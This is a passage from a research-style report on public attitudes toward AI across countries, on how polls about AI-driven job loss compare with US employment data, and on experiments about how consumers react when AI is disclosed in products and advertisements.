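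Young Americans stand out more than Americans in general. Pew found a significant age gap in 19 countries, and in all of them people over 50 were more concerned than people under 35. The gap was 41 points in Greece (59% against 18%) but only seven in the United States, because young Americans were already worried. Among under-35s, 47% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of Germans and 14% of Japanese. The steep rise in worry among young American adults since 2024 may therefore be specific to the United States, or it may happen later in other countries. Pew's foreign interviews ended in late April 2025, too early to show which.

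### What Ipsos finds online

Ipsos has run a yearly online survey, the AI Monitor, since 2022. It asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, that they make them excited, so people can agree with both. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the share who said AI products made them nervous as 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries for the 2025 survey.

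The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is close to the 14-point jump that Pew found in the United States over much the same period. People in many countries seem to have become more uneasy around the same time, in the months after ChatGPT's release, though the comparison is inexact because the list of countries changed from year to year.

In 2025 nervousness about AI rose, but so did the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, from 55% to 59%. In the 2026 survey, that share had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries that took part in both years (Ipsos, 2026). Another 2026 poll, by the British research firm Public First, questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson reported in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy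 security.

The regional figures for 2026 are the most useful part of the Ipsos data, because they show where the difference between continents lies:

| Region | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | 52 |
| Latin America | 56 | 47 |
| Europe | 39 | 50 |
| North America | 29 | 65 |

Asians and Europeans are about equally nervous about AI, but excitement is 25 points higher in Asia. On these numbers, it is wrong to describe Asia as unworried, as people often do. North Americans are the least excited and the most nervous.

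### China, Indonesia and India

Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and fewer than half were nervous about it. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by nine points, and 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. In both countries more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Pew did not survey China, so these figures cannot be compared with a random sample, and some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

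Indonesia appears in both surveys, with different results. It is near the top of the Ipsos ranking for excitement, but in Pew's face-to-face interviews, 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited and 32% mainly concerned, both close to the median for the 25 countries. The two pollsters ask different questions, which would explain why the percentages differ, but it explains much less well why Indonesia ranks near the top in one survey and near the middle in the other.

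India is harder to classify. Nervousness about AI rose 14 points there between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country Ipsos surveyed, while excitement rose two points. Pew found that only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, but just 16% were mainly excited, and about a quarter gave no answer. A good part of India's apparent calm comes from unfamiliarity, since fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI.

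### Who is in an online sample

An online panel can only include people who have a device, a connection, and enough spare time and literacy to fill in questionnaires. That covers nearly everybody in Sweden, but it leaves out a large part of the population in India or Nigeria, where the people it includes are younger, more urban and better educated than the rest. They also like AI more. Poushter and colleagues found in many countries that people who were online almost constantly, and people who had heard a lot about AI, were more likely to be mainly excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

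If a third of a country's adults are reachable online, and 60% of them are excited about AI but only 15% of the others are, an online poll will report 60% when the true national figure is 30%. In a country where 95% are reachable, the same gap would shift the result by about two points. The error therefore moves poor countries up the optimism ranking while barely changing the results for rich ones.

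In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The researchers say the differences between countries persist after controlling for age and education. But these controls adjust only for differences within the sample, and a Nigerian with little schooling who belongs to an online panel is probably not much like one who has never been online.

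### Are richer, heavier-using countries more negative?

The Ipsos regional figures fit the claim that people in richer countries are less optimistic about AI, since North America and Europe are the least excited regions. But Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, is also one of the most optimistic.

Pew's data barely support the idea that people in richer countries are more concerned about AI. Counting each country equally, an average of 36% of people were mainly concerned in the 16 high-income countries and 32% in the nine middle-income ones (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey). Leaving out people who gave no answer, the averages are 37% and 35%. Excitement averaged 16% in both groups. Wealth does predict awareness, with a correlation of 0.81 between income per head and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI. (A correlation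 of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.) But the correlation between awareness and concern is only about 0.4, and it drops to about 0.2 when people who gave no answer are left out. Concern also varied widely among the high-income countries, from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy.

Whether countries that use AI more are also more negative about it depends on the figures for use. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, the countries with the most use at work also have the most trust in AI. But Stanford HAI's figures for whole populations show use rising strongly with income per head, so the heaviest users are the rich countries, some of them negative about AI and some not. YouGov, in a comparison of Western countries, also cautions that self-reported use is unreliable because people misremember what they use and often don't know that a product contains AI.

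Even a solid pattern between countries would say nothing about whether using AI makes a *person* more negative. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming so the ecological fallacy. Imagine two countries:

- In the first, 80% of adults use AI. Of the users 40% are worried, and of the non-users 60%, so the national figure is 44%.
- In the second, 20% use AI. Of the users 15% are worried, and of the non-users 35%, so the national figure is 31%.

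The country with more AI users is more worried, even though users in each country are 20 points less worried than non-users. This can happen when national conditions such as the news media, politics or the job market set the overall level of worry.

Within countries, less connected and less educated people generally worry more about AI, regardless of how the countries rank against each other. In Greece, 20% of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education were more concerned than people with more.

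### Britain

Britons are about as anxious about AI as Americans in Ipsos' polling and less anxious in Pew's. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in 2026, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous, against an average of 50% across 32 countries, and 29% said they were excited, down eight points in a year. The share seeing more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

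Official statistics also show opinion of AI getting worse. The Office for National Statistics has asked people since November 2023 whether they think AI will benefit them, and the share who disagreed in June 2026 was the highest so far. It has updated the definition of AI that it gives respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry again in September, but this was in a week of prominent warnings about AI's dangers, so some of the increase could be temporary.

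YouGov also polled Britons about AI companies that autumn. Most had a negative opinion of them, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, and *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) put the share who were not fans at three in five. Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular, but they have millions of customers, so a poor reputation does not necessarily predict poor sales. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, found that half of Britons used AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust.

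In other British polls, people were less positive when asked about AI and humanity than when asked about a tool that many people use. In May 2026, researchers at King's College London found that 41% of the public were afraid of AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Two months later, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reported that 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 70% were concerned about the risks, so at least 47% were both. In a YouGov survey of December 2025, 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

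Familiarity with AI has not eased British anxiety about it. In another King's College London study, published in July 2026, more than 40% of people were limiting their use of AI. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who co-wrote the study, said that "even the people who use it most are ambivalent".

### Why countries differ

Researchers have done relatively little to test the possible explanations. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. About 28% covered the United States, and only about 10% compared several countries.

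People in fast-growing economies may see AI as the next step in the growth that has already made them better off. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, the countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy (Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). This is weak evidence because the same people answered both questions, and expecting AI to bring prosperity is nearly the same attitude as being excited about it. A proper test would use each country's actual growth record.

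**Trust in government.** Ipsos asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. An average of 54% did, with Singapore at 81%, Indonesia at 76% and the United States last at 31%. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, those where more people trusted their own country to regulate AI tended to have fewer people who were mainly concerned about it. The correlation is about −0.5, with or without non-answerers. This is stronger than the correlation between awareness and concern, but it weakens to roughly −0.35 without India and Greece, the two extremes.

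It is unclear whether trusting their country to regulate AI makes people worry less, since people who like AI may simply find it easier to believe that someone can control it. Liking AI doesn't explain all of that trust, though, because supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries Pew surveyed. Trust is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it has many exceptions. Australians trust their country to regulate AI and still worry, while the Japanese are distrustful and fairly calm.

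People in rich countries may worry more about AI because more of them do office work that chatbots can do. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 33% of Americans thought AI would make their own job better, compared with 40% worldwide, and people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more hopeful. But Japan and South Korea also have many office workers, and people there are much less concerned than people in Brazil. These surveys don't separate office workers from others within each country, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

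In some countries people are readier to agree with whatever statement a survey offers. This would explain how Asia-Pacific respondents can be the most excited and also slightly more nervous than Europeans. Their figures for excitement and nervousness add up to 116%, compared with 89% for Europeans. It would also help explain why Indonesia looks ordinary in Pew's survey, where respondents can't agree with everything. It can't be the full explanation, because Indonesians and Chinese would then have been unusually nervous too, and they were not. Pew's question also offers a middle answer, and a habit of choosing it may account for some of South Korea's 61% and Japan's 55%, and make both countries look calmer than they are.

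Gallup's World Poll may allow a better comparison. In 2026 Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft, but the results are not yet available. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, people refused to choose; one Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no items for each feeling. These will record mixed feelings better than a forced choice, but they also let people who tend to agree with everything do so again.

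## Polls about jobs, set against employment data

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but most American workers expect to keep their own. Employment data up to the middle of 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they do show weaker employment among workers in their early twenties in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of that weakness AI has caused.

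### The country's jobs and one's own

In June 2026, 71% of American adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among under-30s and from 66% to 74% among people aged 30 to 49. It rose by three to five points among people aged 50 and over, so adults under 50 accounted for about five points of the seven-point overall rise.

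Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found that 79% expected fewer jobs in May 2026, up from 73% a year earlier. Among under-30s, the share rose 13 points to 75%, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Gallup found more pessimists than Pew even though it asked about a shorter period, but the gap disappears if we leave out the people who gave Pew no opinion, since 83% of the rest expected fewer jobs. In February, YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found that 63% expected fewer jobs, about the same as in September 2025.

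People worry much less about their own jobs. Gallup surveys a large random sample of employed adults every quarter, and 23,717 took part in February 2026. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) reported in *‘I don’t need help’* that 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. The figure was 23% among workers in organisations that had adopted AI. More workers said yes when Gallup asked about worry instead of likelihood. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

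The two kinds of answer are compatible. If AI removed one job in 20, everyone who predicted "fewer jobs" would be right, and so would 95% of the workers who expected to keep theirs. The longer period in the national questions explains only part of the gap. In a Fox News poll from March 2026, about six in ten registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created over just five years, while about seven in ten of those with jobs were not very or not at all concerned about losing their own to it.

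In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with averages of 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. The overall average is close to Gallup's 18%, but Gallup's figure is the share of people who thought they would probably lose their job. A minority with very high guesses can pull up an average, and more than half of the non-users put their risk below 5%.

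Workers' 20% estimate of their chance of losing a job to AI within two years is hard to take literally. It comes to about 10.6% a year. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13%. For both figures to hold, AI would have to account for about four-fifths of all the job loss that workers expect. Hartley and colleagues say that the 20% slightly exceeds the normal two-year rate of job loss from all causes, but the 16% rate they quote is a one-year figure elsewhere in the same paper. Workers' guesses about AI are therefore high, but they don't exceed the ordinary risk of losing a job over the same period.

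### Workers who use AI more are more afraid

Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* follows Gallup's panel of workers through four waves between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely as those who used it a few times a month or year to say their job was "very likely" to disappear within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points.

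Only 3% to 4% of all workers gave that answer, so "twice as likely" still describes a small share. According to Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, a little over a quarter of workers were frequent users in early 2026. If frequent users were twice as likely as other workers to be this afraid, roughly 6% of them would be, compared with roughly 3% of other workers.

Workers who strongly agreed that their organisation cared about their wellbeing, or that they were respected at work, were also six to seven points less likely to expect to lose their job. This mattered mainly for frequent AI users. The extra fear that went with frequent use was 6.8 points smaller among workers who gave the highest rating for respect, and 11.1 points smaller among those who felt cared for. Makridis's working paper behind the article, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (2026), gives somewhat different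 figures. It puts the extra fear among frequent users at 3 to 12.9 points, depending on the statistical model, and the largest reduction from a caring employer at 9.0 points. The direction of these effects seems solid, but their size is uncertain.

Gallup surveys the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could compare each worker's answers over time. This rules out explanations based on things that stay fixed, such as a gloomy temperament, but not those based on things that change at the same time as AI use. For example, a company might announce that it will reorganise around AI, which could lead its staff both to use AI every day and to fear for their jobs. Causation could also run the other way, if frightened workers take up AI to make themselves harder to replace. The same problem applies to management, since a worker who hears rumours of cuts will probably stop believing that the company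 cares.

The article nevertheless states that "AI use raises anxiety about job displacement", while the working paper's abstract reports only that the two are associated. Establishing cause would take an experiment in which an employer gave AI tools, or better-trained managers, to randomly chosen teams. Gallup sells advice on managing employees, the remedy the article recommends.

Hartley and colleagues found the same pattern in a different sample. Among people of similar background in the same broad occupation, those who used AI ten more hours a week rated their risk of losing their job to it 3.2 points higher. The median user spent only five hours a week with AI, so the difference is modest for most people. The most fearful users were also more likely to use AI for programming and technology design, and less likely to use it for writing (34%, against 49% of the less fearful). Hartley and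 colleagues suggest that workers learn from experience how much of their job AI can do. That is plausible, but programmers may have other reasons to worry, such as the news about their industry.

### Why some workers refuse AI tools

About half of American employees use AI at work once a year or never, and fear of losing their job is not one of the main reasons they give. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons given by workers whose employers provide AI tools. Workers could choose more than one reason.

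| Reason | Non-users (%) | Infrequent users (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46 | 36 |
| Worried about data privacy, security or compliance | 43 | 38 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43 | 25 |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39 | 22 |

Habit and privacy worries are common in both groups, but far more non-users object on ethical grounds or see no use for AI in their work. O'Brien and Sanders add that about a quarter of non-users had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful, and about two in ten didn't feel prepared to use it well. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) also lists fear of being replaced as a reason, but below ethics and privacy. Some people may prefer to tell a pollster that they object on principle than that they are afraid, so fear could be ranked too low.

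Many workers use AI for some tasks and refuse it for others. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, told the Associated Press about using AI every week for mundane tasks but not for making slides, a skill that took time to learn. Elizabeth Bloch, a lawyer in Louisiana, uses ChatGPT to make letters more diplomatic but distrusts it for legal research because it makes things up.

### The evidence that AI is hurting young workers

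The strongest evidence of harm comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It sorts occupations by exposure to AI, roughly the share of their tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

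In August 2026 the same three economists published an update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), with data up to June. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI, but the gap for young workers had reached 19%, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. The actual fall in young workers' employment was smaller than 19%. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

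The economists found that the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist them, and it was larger in jobs that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but the economists caution that it doesn't prove AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it was visible before generative AI came into wide use. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Since the economists improved how they process the data, the estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have depended more on modelling choices, and the original 16% was an estimate of that kind.

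Critics have offered two main alternative explanations. One is that higher interest rates made firms cut hiring after 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain well a fall concentrated among beginners. They added in their August update that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

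The other alternative is that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. A study of more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, summarised by Nemecek for the American nonprofit SSTI, found that graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and taking longer to find them. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall took them below it. Both sides could be partly right if AI worsened a decline that had already started. I think the data so far can't show how much of the decline is due to AI.

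### The evidence that AI has had little effect

Hartley and colleagues compared occupations before and after ChatGPT's release to see whether those more exposed to AI did worse. They found no statistically significant change in job postings or in the rate of job loss. Postings were 2.7% lower for every ten points of AI adoption, as predicted from an occupation's exposure, but the margin of error included zero. They conclude that the data rule out anything close to mass displacement.

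I mostly agree, but the study can't rule out effects that would matter a lot to the people affected. Its margin of error allows for a rise of up to 0.37 points in the monthly rate of moving from a job into unemployment, an increase of a third from a base of about 1.1%. The postings data end in February 2025, and the study doesn't examine young workers separately. When the researchers used a different exposure score, from the AI company Anthropic, postings fell by a statistically significant 11%. They distrust that result because Anthropic's score reflects where people already use AI, and firms under pressure to cut costs may be the most eager to adopt it.

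Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied the group that should be most vulnerable. Using the US government's monthly household survey, they found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with previous summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. They still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, although this made the unemployment rate itself nearly two points higher. But a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so openings in exposed occupations could still have fallen.

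Surveys of businesses and workers also suggest little displacement. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in the summer of 2026. In his Fortune article *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), he reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had found a job that AI created and 9% had earned a promotion related to it. Dixon notes that this agrees with the Yale Budget Lab's tracking of the US labour market, which has found no widespread effect. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, reports Gallup data in which only 1%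 of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason.

These surveys would miss the kind of harm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. Everyone in Dixon's sample had a job, so it left out anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another. More importantly, people who were never hired have no lost job to report, and they usually can't know that AI was the reason.

Economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks have reached conclusions somewhere in between:

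- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers there were not losing jobs faster, but were taking longer to find new ones.
- An analysis by the Dallas Fed found lower employment in exposed occupations only among younger workers, with a slight effect on overall unemployment. It attributed this mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the workforce, as students do, and not to the unemployed taking longer to find jobs.
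- Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, found that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

They differ on the mechanism, but all three are consistent with a real effect on a small group. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 0.6% of all jobs. That would be easy to miss in national totals, especially if many of the affected workers found other work.

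### Fewer students are choosing computer science

Students choosing a degree are betting on the job market several years ahead, so their choices are more informative than poll answers. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment was steady, and health programmes grew 6.2% at four-year colleges.

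The fall follows a long boom. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, for example, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 a year later (MarketWatch, 2026). Some decline was likely after growth like that, and students may also be reacting to technology layoffs that had little to do with AI. Enrolment figures don't record students' reasons, but AI probably played some part, since students are leaving one of the fields where people use AI most, at a time when young adults' fear for the country's jobs is rising quickly.

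### Which fears the data can test

Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no sign of this by August. The data also don't fit the belief that AI is already putting large numbers of Americans out of work, but they fit fairly well with the view that it is making some first jobs harder to get. In *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*, Marken and Ash (2026) report that two in three employers now want different things from entry-level staff because of AI, though that need not mean they hire fewer of them.

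Most of the poll answers are about later years, however:

| Expectation | Result | Asked | Period ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losing one's job to AI within two years (AI users) | 25% average chance | From early 2025 | From early 2027 |
| Losing one's job to AI within two years (all workers) | 20% average chance | March 2026 | March 2028 |
| Losing one's job to technology within five years | 18% of workers | February 2026 | February 2031 |
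| Fewer US jobs within ten years | 79% of adults | May 2026 | May 2036 |
| Fewer US jobs within 20 years | 71% of adults | June 2026 | June 2046 |

The two-year guesses are the easiest to check, and the earliest look far too high. For those to be right, about a quarter of the people who used AI at work in early 2025 would have to lose their jobs to it by early 2027, and nothing close to that appears in the data up to mid-2026.

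The longer forecasts depend on what AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it, and employment data from 2025 is weak evidence about either. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who thinks companies are using AI as a scapegoat for job cuts, argues that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs they were cutting. If he is right, AI can't have caused much of the early gap among young workers. But the studies that found no effect in 2023–25 would also be poor evidence about the future, because AI couldn't yet do those jobs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, a forecast that covers several more years.

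Hartley and colleagues say their data can't show whether frightened workers are right that job losses are coming or are misjudging a technology that will change jobs more than it removes them. Even in 2046 it will be hard to tell whether Pew's respondents were right, because the population will have changed and nobody will be able to count the jobs that would have existed without AI.

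## Experiments on products, services and advertisements labelled as AI

People who learn that AI was involved in a product or an advertisement usually rate it slightly lower, but sometimes higher. The average effect in experiments is much smaller than polls about AI in marketing suggest. Much of the gap arises because pollsters ask about AI that people know is there, while shoppers often don't notice it.

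In the basic experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and show both the same offer, but only one group sees an AI label. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything else, including how they already feel about AI. If their average answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can conclude that the label caused the difference, which they can't do from a poll. Like polls, though, most of these experiments measure stated preferences, because participants spend no money.

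### The 2024 study behind the headlines

A 2024 study by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu did much to popularise the claim that the word "AI" puts buyers off. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), they ran a series of experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, participants read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". Those who saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers found the same effect in all eight product and service categories tested, and it was stronger for "high-risk" purchases such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. They traced it to lower emotional trust in products whose descriptions mention AI.

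Rogelberg (2024), in *'Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?'*, described the comparison differently, as one between products labelled "AI-powered" and products labelled "high tech". If that is right, the control description was not neutral, because "high tech" is also a selling point. The experiments would then show that "AI-powered" sells worse than another flattering phrase, and a shop that simply deleted the word "AI" might gain less than the results suggest.

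Gursoy told Fortune that AI threatens people's sense of what it means to be human, but an experiment on product descriptions can't support a claim that broad. Gursoy also gave a more ordinary explanation, that many people can't see why a coffee maker or a vacuum cleaner needs AI. Neither the university nor Fortune reported how much purchase intentions dropped.

### Labels that raise expectations

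An AI label can also make people expect more. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three conditions. In one, they used the mouse with no supposed help. In another, they believed that AI was predicting and smoothing their movements. In the third, they believed that it was also reading their heart rate and perspiration through a sensor, which actually measured nothing. The researchers staged a small connection error to make the story convincing.

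The students expected to do better with the supposed AI. After 675 clicks each, their speed and accuracy were no different, and they did not find the mouse easier to use. The sample was too small to detect a slight improvement. Nearly all the students came from technical subjects, so other people might have been less impressed by the claim about AI.

*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that people can be more willing to buy from a company when an AI, rather than a human, handles its moral compliance. On a seven-point scale, the 396 participants' purchase intentions averaged 5.14 with the AI and 4.64 with the human for a product with little moral risk, and 4.86 and 4.48 for one with more. People may trust a machine to apply rules without favouritism, even if they would not want it to write personal messages.

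### Two decades of experiments, pooled

The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants. Most of the experiments compared AI with a human doing the same job, so they cover more than labels on products. An effect size of this kind, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

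$$d = \frac{\text{average for AI} - \text{average for the alternative}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The average was −0.21, or about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale with a typical spread of answers. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the AI version would give the lower rating about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI made no difference. The margin of error runs from −0.29 to −0.14, so the average is almost certainly negative.

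The *prediction interval* is more useful to a company deciding whether to mention AI. The true effect in a new, similar experiment would probably fall within this range, which runs from about −1.2, a strong rejection of AI, to 0.8, a strong preference for it. The two intervals differ so much because averaging hundreds of results gives a precise estimate of the average but doesn't make the individual situations any more alike. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.21, about a third of them are positive. Consumers therefore dislike AI on average, but that average is a poor predictor of how they will react to any particular product.

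Zehnle and colleagues compared situations to find out where the dislike is strongest:

| Situation | Effect sizes | Average *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in the form of a robot | 13 | −0.83 |
| AI described as an algorithm | 215 | −0.24 |
| AI described as an assistant | 98 | −0.22 |
| AI acts with extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI acts with limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| AI performs worse than the alternative | 28 | −0.53 |
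| AI performs equally well | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | 35 | −0.11 |
| AI compared with a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| AI compared with a non-expert | 83 | 0.01 |

People objected most to robots, though only 13 results support this finding. They hardly objected when AI had limited autonomy, which suggests that an AI that helps a doctor or a shop assistant meets less resistance than one that decides alone. People preferred a human expert to AI, but had no preference between AI and a human without expertise.

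AI aversion means rating something lower because it comes from AI, even when its quality is the same. The rows on performance help separate this from reasonable doubts about quality. Where AI performed equally well, people still rated it 0.23 lower, so some of the dislike is aversion. But 275 of the 440 results came from experiments with no information about relative performance. Participants in those experiments may have guessed that the AI was worse, which was often a reasonable guess in 2012 or 2018.

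Aversion also shrank over time, with an average effect of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later period, judgements of AI's competence were no longer negative (0.02), but feelings about AI (−0.17) and intentions and actions (−0.19) still were. Part of the change might be because researchers studied different kinds of AI in different years.

The meta-analysis doesn't cover the backlash, because the studies it pools were all published by 2023. Many of their participants had never used a chatbot. Most of the experiments took place before the sharp rise in American worry that Pew measured between December 2022 and August 2023, and all of them took place before the rise among young adults after 2024. Extending the trend from −0.42 to −0.12 therefore wouldn't show that aversion had vanished by 2026.

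Zehnle and colleagues also argue that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, and that some of the resistance is an artefact of research methods. The evidence is mixed. Effects were somewhat smaller when participants had real incentives (−0.16, against −0.22) and when researchers recorded behaviour rather than answers (−0.14, against −0.23), but both differences could be due to chance. The effect was slightly larger in field settings (−0.25), but only 21 of the 440 results came from the field. The clearest difference was between study designs. Participants who saw both the AI and the alternative marked AI down by 0.38, twice as much as participants who saw only one of them. Shopping rarely draws attention to AI in the way a side-by-side comparison does.

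### Disclosing AI in advertisements

Since 2023 researchers have concentrated on generative AI, and especially on advertisements that disclose it. Maurer and Buchbauer (2025), in *The Taste of Effort*, showed 220 people the same AI-made picture of a plant-based burger. They told half that the restaurant had made it with the image generator DALL-E 3, and the other half that the restaurant's marketing department had made it. The group told about the AI rated the restaurant's effort on the advertisement 0.82 points lower on a seven-point scale. People who saw less effort expected the burger to taste worse, and those who expected it to taste worse were less inclined to buy it.

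Multiplying the three links gives the effect of the whole chain:

$$-0.816 \times 0.149 \times 0.834 \approx -0.10$$

The effect of a tenth of a point is tiny because each step passes on only part of the one before. The experiment found no statistically significant effect of the label on purchase intentions apart from this chain. The evidence for the chain is also weaker than the evidence that the label affected perceived effort, because the researchers assigned the label at random but only measured effort and taste. Someone who already disliked the look of the burger might have rated both low.

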